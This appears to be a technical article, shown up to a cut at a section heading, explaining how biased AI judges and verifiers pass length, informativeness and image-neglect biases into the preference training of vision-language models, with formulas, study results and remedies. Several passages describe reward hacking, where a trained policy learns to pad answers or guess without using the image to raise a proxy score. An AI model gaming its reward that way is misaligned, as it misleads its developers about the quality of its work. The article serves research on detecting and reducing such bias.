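# Bias from AI judges and verifiers in the preference training of multimodal models

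## How AI judges and verifiers supply the training signal

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. Most of those discussed here read images or video and answer in text. After training such a model on large collections of images and text, developers usually add preference training, which teaches it to give answers that an evaluator rates highly. The evaluators were originally people, but people are slow and expensive, so developers have passed much of the work to AI judges and verifiers. AI judges are models that score an answer or choose the better of two. Verifiers check whether an output meets a stated condition, such as matching a known answer.

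The model being trained, called the policy, receives only the evaluator's verdicts and has no direct access to the quality its developers want. Judge bias is a consistent tendency for those verdicts to reward something else, such as length or a confident tone. Training can pass this bias on to the policy.

Suppose a photograph shows two bicycles leaning against a brick wall, and the question is how many bicycles there are. One candidate answer is "There are two bicycles." The other is "There are three bicycles, a blue one with a wicker basket and two black ones, leaning against a brick wall in late sun." A judge that favours detail picks the second answer, even though the first is correct. This mistake can reach the policy through a reward model, through direct preference optimisation, or as a score during reinforcement learning.

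### Labels for a reward model

The judge's choice turns the two answers into a preference pair, with the long answer as the preferred one, $y_w$, and the short answer as the rejected one, $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). Developers can collect many such pairs and train a reward model on them, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it amounts to

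$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input (photograph plus question), $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $\succ$ reads "beats". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\phi$, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

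$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained multimodal reward models with this loss, giving the model an image, a question and one answer at a time. To build one, they replaced the word-predicting layer of a vision-language model with a linear layer that outputs a single number.

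Nothing in the loss refers to the truth about the photograph. If the label has the three-bicycle answer as the winner, training raises that answer's score by whatever features happen to do the job. The reward model then goes on to score answers that no judge has ever seen, so a habit picked up from a few thousand labels applies to everything the policy writes afterwards. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to solve

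$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the average is over the inputs and the answers the policy samples for them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy differs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. The penalty limits how far a faulty score can shift the policy, but it does not correct the score.

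### Labels for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that any policy that solves the problem above reveals the reward it was solving for: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same input, so the extra term cancels. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the policy's implicit reward for an answer, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Substitution then gives a loss on the policy itself:

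$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The log-ratio inside $s_\theta$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ sets its scale. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the two implicit rewards. In the bicycle example, this makes "three bicycles" more probable relative to "two bicycles" than it was under the starting policy.

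Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO weights every pair by $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's, so a pair gets more weight the more the policy's implicit reward favours the rejected answer. Suppose other pairs have already trained the policy to favour the short, correct answer by two units of implicit reward. A correct label on the bicycle pair would then carry a weight of 0.12, and a mistaken one 0.88, about seven times as much. The many correct labels around a single mistake still outweigh it, but they may not outweigh a few hundred mistakes in the same direction.

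In the multimodal version, $x$ includes the image, so the policy has access to it but might not use it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed every image from the preference data in *MDPO*, and DPO scored about as well as before on a hallucination test.

### A score during reinforcement learning

The last route needs no stored pairs. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the evaluator scores each one on the spot, and the scores drive the next update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a mathematical language model, is a widely used algorithm of this kind. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, sets it out, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers, the evaluator gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage

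$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. A clipping rule caps the size of each update, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model again goes into the objective. DeepSeek used groups of 16.

Because the formula subtracts the group's mean score, overrating every answer in the group by the same amount has no effect. Slightly overrating one kind of answer can have a large effect, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any difference in scores to a standard size. Suppose the policy writes three short, correct answers and one long, wrong one, and the judge gives each short answer 0.60 and the long one 0.90. The long answer's advantage is +1.73 and each short answer's is −0.58. The advantages would be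 the same if the judge gave the long answer 0.61. When nothing else separates the answers, a bias of 0.01 therefore affects training as much as a bias of 0.30. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a related side effect, extra weight for questions on which correctness varies little, and a proposal to drop the division. The drawback of dropping it is less weight on hard questions where only a few of the sampled answers are right.

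### Who labelled the early datasets

Much of the research on biased labels uses three vision-language preference datasets from 2023 and 2024, which differ in who or what decided which answer was better.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) took its preferences from human annotators. A multimodal model called Muffin answered about 1,400 prompts, and the annotators corrected only the passages that the image contradicted. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, so that the two would differ only in the errors. In the long bicycle answer, for example, an annotator would change "three" to "two", delete the bicycle that is not there, and leave the wall and the late sun alone. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

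*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with an AI judge. It collected 82,400 instructions covering 67,000 images and drew answers from a pool of 12 vision-language models, using at least four models per instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and four answers together, and rated each answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. Within each pair of answers, the one with the higher average across the three ratings became the preferred answer, and ties were dropped. This produced 399,400 pairs at about $0.004 per instruction, roughly one forty-fifth of the cost of human annotation.

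Li, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4V's judgments with people's on 200 randomly chosen comparisons. GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The team then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model, on GPT-4V's labels. The model's score on the perception half of MME, a broad test of vision-language ability, rose from 1439.1 to 1539.6. When they instead labelled the longest answer as the winner, the score fell to 1333.5, so GPT-4V's labels reflected much more than length. Length may still have had some influence, and the team warned that GPT-4V could favour verbose but inaccurate answers. They also noticed that scores for visual faithfulness and helpfulness had nearly the same distribution, and suspected that GPT-4V gave answers that seemed helpful credit for matching the picture too. The similar distributions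 are weak evidence for this, since good models may be good at both.

POVID created preference pairs without comparing answers. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took 17,000 question-and-answer examples from the LLaVA-Instruct-150K dataset and treated the existing answers as preferred. To make the rejected answers, they had GPT-4V rewrite the existing ones with plausible errors. These were objects that often appear together with the ones in the picture, wrong relations between objects, wrong colours and other attributes, or faulty reasoning steps. In a second stage, they added noise to the images during training and used the policy's responses to the noisy images as further rejected text. This method guarantees a correct label if the original answer was correct, but there is some reason to doubt that it was.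 According to Li, Xie and colleagues, the LLaVA data came from feeding written descriptions of images to ChatGPT or GPT-4. The preferred answers were therefore written by a language model that had not seen the images, while a second model wrote the errors, possibly in a recognisable style of its own.

### Rules and judges in current training

In recipes published in 2025 and 2026, much of the training signal now comes from scores given during reinforcement learning, often by a rule. In *HopChain* (2026), which is typical for image questions, the reward is 1 if the policy's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference answer to the bicycle question is "2", the short answer earns 1 and the long one earns 0, regardless of its detail about the wicker.

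Such a rule still has to recognise "two" as "2". The developers of GLM-4.5V, another Chinese vision-language model, note in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem but different answers when the task is to transcribe text from an image. They wrote a separate verifier for each domain and recommend unit tests for all of them. A fixed rule always gives the same input the same verdict, so its mistakes repeat. For example, a verifier that fails to recognise number words will penalise them in every batch.

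Rules cannot reliably score answers to open-ended questions such as "What is going on in this picture?", because nobody can list every acceptable answer. For such questions, *VisionThink* (2025) uses a language model as judge. The judge compares the text of the policy's answer with a reference answer, without seeing the image, and returns 0 or 1. The two-valued score is a deliberate guard against misjudgement. It is sensible given how GRPO uses rewards, since a bias too weak to change the verdict does not affect the reward. Other systems show the judge the image. One experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a large vision-language model the image, the question and the response, and had it grade how well the response was grounded in the image. A judge that has no reference answer to rely on must interpret the image correctly itself.

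Large training runs mix these methods. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that the first phase of reinforcement learning for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL used about 30,000 queries whose answers a rule or a code executor could check. A second, broader phase combined rules for things like format with judgments from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3, which compared each response with a reference. The developers say the rules helped curb reward hacking, while the judges kept valid answers from being marked wrong for unusual wording. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods within a single answer. They break the grading into criteria, use a deterministic verifier for those a program can check, and leave the rest to a judge. Their model gained 4.7 points over its starting point across 15 benchmarks and beat the same model trained with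 whole-task verification.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained models with rewards from rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most on data whose answers were hard to check. Rule-based verifiers also reward the final answer regardless of how the policy reached it. A policy that guesses "two" for every photograph of bicycles, without using the photograph, therefore gets the full reward whenever the guess is right.

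### Random and consistent error

All evaluators make mistakes. Developers usually summarise these mistakes as a single rate of agreement with people or with known answers, but that rate leaves out what matters most for training.

In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, the correct answer is more detailed in 80, and the wrong answer is more detailed in the other 20, as with the bicycles. Two judges each choose correctly on 80% of the pairs. Judge A's errors are random, while Judge B errs on exactly the 20 pairs where the wrong answer is more detailed. The table shows how often each judge picks the more detailed answer, with Judge A's figures as averages.

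| Pairs | Judge A picks the more detailed answer | Judge B picks the more detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where the correct answer is more detailed | 64 | 80 |
| 20 where the wrong answer is more detailed | 4 | 20 |
| All 100 | 68 | 100 |

Training pushes a learner toward the rule that best predicts the judge's labels. For Judge A, "choose the correct answer" predicts 80 labels and "choose the more detailed answer" predicts 68, so training favors correctness. For Judge B, correctness still predicts 80 labels, but detail predicts all of them, so training favors detail even though the developers intended the learner to choose correct answers.

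A reward model with only two weights, one on correctness and one on detail, shows the same result numerically when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. When the model is fitted to Judge A's labels, the weight on correctness settles at about 1.39 and the weight on detail at zero. Judge A's random errors lower the model's confidence but do not bias it. When the model is fitted to Judge B's labels, the weight on correctness levels off near 0.69, while the weight on detail grows for as long as training continues.

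Judge B is an extreme case, but a partial bias also affects the fitted weights. If ten of the judge's 20 mistakes fall on pairs where the wrong answer is more detailed, detail predicts the labels exactly as well as correctness does, and the two get equal weights.

More data helps with Judge A but not with Judge B. Taking the majority of three independent votes from Judge A cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%, and more pairs make the estimate of the weights steadier. Judge B gives the same vote each time, so repeating it doesn't reduce the error. Yu, Yao and colleagues drew this distinction when they split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into the truly preferred behaviour, a shallow bias that correlates with the labels, and random variation in wording. The random variation slows learning and increases the amount of data needed, while fitting the shallow bias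 teaches the model the wrong behaviour. The 76% agreement between GPT-4V and human annotators on VLFeedback is compatible with either kind of judge, because it doesn't show whether the disagreements in the other 24% are random or systematic.

A shortcut is a cue, such as detail, that predicts the label in training but is not the quality the label was meant to record. Shortcuts are hard to detect because they work well on data from the same source. A reward model that has learned only "more detail is better" would score 100% on new labels from Judge B but 80% on the true labels. Li, Wen and colleagues found text-only shortcuts in all three datasets above, including the one with human labels.

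The problem gets worse when a policy starts to optimise the shortcut. The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the real goal. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as $\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, the true value of an answer minus its proxy reward. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^{*}$. It is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the 100 pairs, detail went with correctness 80% of the time. But a policy can easily add details such as baskets and late sun to any answer, so after enough training that association may no longer hold for the policy's own answers.

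Developers can guard against biases they know about. To label 66,000 text-only pairs for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek queried its judge four times per pair with the answers in random order, averaged the verdicts, and kept only pairs with a clear margin. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the dataset. Random ordering turns a preference for the first position into noise that averaging can reduce, and matching lengths removes length as a cue. Neither step addresses biases that developers haven't identified. DeepSeek found that longer training against its preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, and used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

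## How multimodal judges come to neglect the image

A judge comparing two answers about a photograph needs the image to check details such as the number of bicycles. But the judge can often guess which answer people preferred from the wording alone, because good answers tend to be fuller and better argued. It can therefore agree with people fairly often while making little use of the image, and its labels will then reward convincing text over accurate description.

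### Removing the image

The most direct test is to hide the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had vision-language models judge the same pairs of answers with and without it. They call the difference in accuracy the image reliance score (IRS):

$$\mathrm{IRS} = \Pr\big[f(q,v,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big] - \Pr\big[f(q,y_w,y_l)=y_w\big].$$

Here $f$ is the judge, $q$ the question and $v$ the image, while $y_w$ and $y_l$ are now the answers that human annotators preferred and rejected. A score of zero means that the judge agrees with the annotators equally often whether or not it receives the image.

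The team used two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairwise comparisons from 14 datasets, and VL-RewardBench has 1,247 harder ones, on which several smaller models had made mistakes. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it, so its score, the difference between the two, was 0.99 points. On VL-RewardBench, its accuracy was 61.12% with the image and 57.92% without, a score of 3.20 points. The highest score among six judges was 4.02 points, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

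Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images, but these numbers are not enough to establish that. An image can raise accuracy only on pairs that the judge cannot already decide from the text. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that in most benchmark pairs the answer that fits the picture also reads better, so a judge's accuracy does not show whether it used the image or textual cues. The score also records only net changes. If the image corrects 10 verdicts in 100 and spoils 9, the score is one point, even though the image changed 19 verdicts.

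By contrast, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, found that a judge's accuracy fell towards chance when they replaced the images with a grey square or with images from other items. They tested the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on image-editing and visual-reasoning pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. The result is weaker evidence against image neglect than it appears. In the editing pairs, the candidate answers are themselves images, so a judge without images has nothing to compare. In the reasoning pairs, the model was right only 55.1% of the time with the proper images, so its accuracy could fall only slightly before reaching chance.

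### When the more informative answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues trace the neglect of the image to what they call informativeness bias, a tendency to favour the more informative answer even when it conflicts with the image. They consider an answer more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply, such as explanations, facts or context. In one of their examples, a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer is that the image does not show the name, which is correct. The other is a name supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the image does not show the name.

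To measure the bias, the researchers gave GPT-4o each question and its two answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative regardless of correctness. This divided the benchmark in two. In about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, the annotators had preferred the more informative answer. In the other 32% they had preferred the less informative one, usually because the fuller answer was wrong. The informativeness bias score (IB) is the difference between a judge's accuracy on the two sets:

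$$\mathrm{IB} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer preferred}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer preferred}}.$$

The table gives Zou and colleagues' results for three judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Accuracies are percentages, and the bias scores are in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred | IB | IB after equalising lengths |
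|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 40.2 |

When the less informative answer was the better one, all three judges did worse than chance. Their overall accuracy looks fairly good because such pairs are in the minority. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs at random until the two sets were the same size, accuracy fell to about 55%. This is close to the average of a judge's accuracies on the two sets, which for GPT-4o is 55.8% (from 85.3% and 26.3%). Zou and colleagues regard the balanced figure as closer to the judges' real performance. But the right mix depends on the answers a judge will be given, and a policy that learns to add detail could raise the share of pairs in which the more informative answer is worse.

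The split also helps explain why hiding the image reduces the judges' agreement with the annotators so little. A rule that always chose the more informative answer would agree with the annotators on about 68% of the pairs, and none of the eight judges in the study did better than 67.6% under ordinary prompting. A judge can follow that rule, or something close to it, without seeing the image.

About 70% of GPT-4o's mistakes fell on the 32% of pairs where the less informative answer was better. Its accuracies imply that it chose the more informative answer in about 82 of every 100 pairs and the annotators' choice in about 66. It therefore resembles the hypothetical Judge B more than Judge A, because a learner trained on its verdicts could predict more of them from informativeness than from what people prefer.

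Not all of the gap between the two accuracies is bias. Zou and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to score near zero, which assumes that the two sets are equally difficult, and they probably are not. In the set where annotators preferred the more informative answer, correctness and informativeness usually favoured the same answer, while in the other set they conflicted. Standard judging instructions also list depth and detail as criteria, so a judge that follows them but sometimes misreads the image will do worse where correctness and informativeness conflict. The measured bias therefore reflects both too much weight on informativeness and errors in reading the image. The judges did use the image to some extent. Hiding it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, and the image improved accuracy more in the pairs where informativeness was misleading.

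The labels raise two further doubts. The first is that GPT-4o decided which answers were more informative while also being one of the judges under test. If its labels reflected its own preferences, its bias score would be too high. Human annotators repeated the task on 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o in 91% and 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.82 and 0.88. The bias was also about as large for an unrelated model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, at 60.2 points. GPT-4o's labels therefore probably did not cause the effect.

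The human labels are a bigger problem, because the formula treats them as unbiased by definition. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. In one case, the annotators made the same kind of mistake as the judges: they preferred an answer that counted exactly 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, though the picture clearly showed more than 27. Correcting such a label moves the pair into the set where informativeness misleads, so the measured bias depends partly on the researchers' corrections. Any similar errors they missed would make the judges look less biased than they are.

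### Separating informativeness from length

More informative answers are usually longer, and developers have known for years that AI judges tend to favour long answers. Zou and colleagues therefore computed a length bias in the same way, as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the length bias was 32.9 points and the informativeness bias was 59.0.

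They then removed the length difference by having GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing. They instructed it to add no new information and kept only pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on the first benchmark and from 58.6 to 45.5 on the second. Across four judges, the remaining bias ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

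Length accounts for some of the bias but apparently not most of it. However, the padding may exaggerate the remainder. The procedure filled the shorter answer with repetition, which gave the judge a new reason to reject it. This would lower accuracy where the shorter answer was better and raise it where the shorter answer was worse, widening the gap between the two. A cleaner test would shorten the longer answer without removing any of its claims.

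### Reading the image correctly but following the text

The park example suggests that a judge can read an image correctly and still choose an answer that contradicts it. Zou and colleagues support this with individual cases. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often it happens. They use the term perceptual judgment bias for a judge's failure to mark down an answer that contradicts the image. If $y_c$ is a correct answer, $y_p$ a version of it with a visual error, and $s(x,y)$ the judge's score for answer $y$ to input $x$, an error occurs when

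$$s(x,y_p) \geq s(x,y_c).$$

A tie therefore counts as an error. The judge may err because it misperceives the image and finds the false description accurate, or because it perceives the image correctly but relies on the description in the answer, which Park and colleagues call response anchoring.

To tell misperception from anchoring, the team also asked each judge the original question about the image directly. When a judge failed to favour $y_c$, they counted the error as misperception if it answered this question wrongly and as anchoring if it answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model, erred through misperception in 14.0% of comparisons and through anchoring in 16.4%, or 30.5% in total after rounding. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, which its developers trained as a judge on text-only reasoning examples, the rates were 9.4% and 14.1%, or 23.5% in total.

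More than half of each judge's errors thus occurred on questions that it could answer, so better vision alone would not remove them. The split is only approximate. A judge that misperceives the image but guesses the direct question correctly is counted as anchored, and an anchored judge that makes a reasoning error on the direct question is counted as misperceiving. The percentages are also shares of all comparisons, so a judge may still be much more likely to err when it misperceives an image than when it perceives it correctly.

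Park and colleagues also varied the kind of error. The bicycle photograph from the previous section can illustrate their three types of answer:

- Correct: "One bicycle is blue and one is black, so there are two."
- Visual error only: "One bicycle is blue and two are black, so there are three."
- Visual and reasoning errors: "One bicycle is blue and two are black, so there are four."

A judge can reject the last answer without seeing the photograph, because one and two do not make four. The middle answer is internally consistent, so a judge can find its error only by checking the photograph. The untrained judges distinguished the correct answer from one with both kinds of error more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10% when the error was only visual. High accuracy on answers with both kinds of error is therefore poor evidence that a judge checks the image.

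### BIRCH: comparing answers with a corrected version

If a judge can answer the question but does not use its answer when judging, one remedy is to make it write the answer first. Zou and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o answer each question and then compare the candidates with its reply. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on the pairs where the less informative answer was better, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the others, and overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge began to reject true details because its own short reply did not mention them.

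Their method, BIRCH, builds a fuller reference from the candidate answers. The judge first checks each answer against the image, corrects errors, and removes claims that the image does not support. It then merges the two corrected answers into one, called an anchor, and compares the original answers with it. For the bicycle question, the anchor should include the correct count of two bicycles and the mention of the brick wall, so that the judge can reject the wrong count without penalising the correct detail.

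With BIRCH, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. These are large gains for a method that needs no training. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 90.1% when the more informative answer was better, but 45.3% when it was not, which is still below chance. Its informativeness bias remained at 44.8 points.

BIRCH depends on the judge reading the image correctly. In one failure, a chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok performer. One candidate answer gave that figure and the other gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o put the wrong figure into the anchor, and because the final prompt described the anchor as reliable, the judge chose the wrong answer. BIRCH is thus better suited to correcting anchoring errors than misreadings of the image. Weaker models also gained less from it. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose only from 56.2% to 59.5% on the first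 benchmark.

The method requires one extra pass through the model for every comparison. On a single A100 graphics processor, this raised the average time per comparison for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. A developer who labels a dataset runs the extra pass once per pair, but a judge that supplies rewards during reinforcement learning would have to run it throughout training.

Kumar and colleagues used a related prompt in which the judge describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, and checks the claims against its description before giving scores. Without any training, this raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning.

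### Perception-Judge: training on visual errors

Park and colleagues changed the judge instead of the prompt. They started with MMPR, an existing collection of preference pairs, and used a strong model (GPT-5 in their example) to confirm that each preferred answer matched the known solution. The model then listed three to six relevant visual details, such as colours, counts and positions, and wrote two altered versions of the answer. Both versions changed visual details, but only one also damaged the reasoning. After discarding alterations that left the final answer correct, they had about 3,000 sets of three answers, which they named the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset.

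They trained the judge with GRPO, so the judge was the policy. For each set, it produced five verdicts, each scoring all three answers. The target order was the correct answer first, the answer with only a visual error second, and the answer with both errors last. A verdict received a reward of 1 if it matched this order, 2/3 if one of the three pairwise comparisons was wrong, 1/3 if two were wrong, and 0 if the order was reversed or the format was invalid.

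A judge that recognises bad reasoning but guesses between the other two answers would average a reward of 0.83 under this scheme, so it could earn most of the reward without looking at the image. The rest of the reward still matters under GRPO, because once all five verdicts put the worst answer last, their rewards can differ only through the order of the other two.

Training Flex-Judge-VL-7B in this way produced Perception-Judge and cut total error on answers with only a visual mistake from 23.5% to 14.3%. Anchoring errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6% and misperceptions from 9.4% to 6.7%. Anchoring errors fell more, as one would hope from training that rewards checking the text against the picture.

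The gains were smaller on ordinary answers. Accuracy on the standard MLLM-as-a-Judge comparisons, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. The visual-error test used the same kind of altered answer as the training data, so some of the improvement there may come from recognising how a language model edits an answer. The team also compared training sources, using 10,000 samples from each. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1% with ordinary MMPR pairs, to 64.4% with pairs from the new dataset, and to 64.8% when training rewarded the full order of three answers. Most of the benefit on ordinary answers therefore came from preference training in general, and the visual alterations added little.

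Perception-Judge needs no extra pass for each comparison, but creating it takes substantial resources. The team used eight H100 processors for this version and prepared the data with a proprietary model. They acknowledge that sampling several verdicts per item takes more computation than DPO. Developers also need access to a judge's weights to train it, whereas BIRCH works with any model that accepts prompts.

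### Results on newer judges

Most of the judges above date from 2025 or earlier. More recent models make better use of images, but unevenly. When *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) replaced the real image with a black one, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell on average by 91% of the maximum possible drop, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%.

In a finer intervention, Khanbayov and Kurban took an explanation with a false visual claim and edited the image so that the claim became true. A judge that uses the image should then change its verdict. Their Verdict Grounding Score is the rate at which verdicts change after this edit, minus the rate at which they change after a harmless re-encoding of the image. GPT-4o averaged 0.43 and the newer Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 0.70.

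A low grounding score does not prove that a judge ignores the image, because the judge may have missed the edit. The researchers therefore also measured how often each judge, when shown the original image, scored a correct explanation above one with a visual error. A judge that cannot see the image should succeed at most half the time. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 87% and GPT-4o 65%. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision had a grounding score of zero on science questions but found the false claim every time. That result comes from only 22 questions, but it shows how an auditor could mistake a missed edit for neglect of the image.

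Newer commercial judges also seem less likely to prefer padded answers. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on video-based assistance for blind and low-vision people. GPT-5.4 consistently preferred a redundant version of a good answer in 2.9% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.1%, compared with 19% to 80% for five open models. The redundant versions contained no new information, so this tests length bias, not informativeness bias. The judges that resisted padding were still not good at finding errors. When GPT-5.4 was given an answer with one planted fault and allowed two guesses among 12 fault types, it identified the fault only 52.6% of the time.

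In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of how persuasive text affects newer judges. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to accept or reject each answer without a reference. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, but 29.7% of those with a plain justification and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning. Generic filler did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to support for the particular answer and not just to extra text.

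Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject correct answers, from 23.3% of the time to 12.6% with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate willingness to accept answers from the ability to tell right from wrong. With $R_w$ as the share of wrong answers rejected, $R_c$ as the share of correct answers rejected, and $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two measures are

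$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w)+z(R_c)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means a judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it is more lenient. Explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while $d'$ showed no clear change.

The effect of this leniency depends on the training method. If both answers in a pair come with explanations, equal leniency towards each largely cancels out. It does not cancel when only one answer has an explanation, or when a judge scores sampled answers separately and only some include explanations. On several numerical rating scales, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15, where ratings range from 0 to 1. With GRPO, an advantage of that size could be enough to favour a wrong answer with a well-argued explanation.

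The effect persisted on a set of easy questions, which the judges answered with 93.2% accuracy on average. Persuasive explanations cut their rejection of deliberately wrong answers on this set from 84% to 77%, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding about anchoring. The judges still made some use of the image, since replacing it with a blank one reduced $d'$ in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

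Two of the judges were exceptions on the main test, rejecting more wrong answers when a plain justification was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% without an explanation to 67.7% with one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. But Luna became more lenient on a second dataset, about locating objects in images, so its resistance may not carry over to other tasks.

Cai and colleagues also tested simple prompt changes on ten judges. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised the rate at which they rejected persuasively argued wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effects varied widely by model. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

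## Judges' preference for particular models, positions and styles

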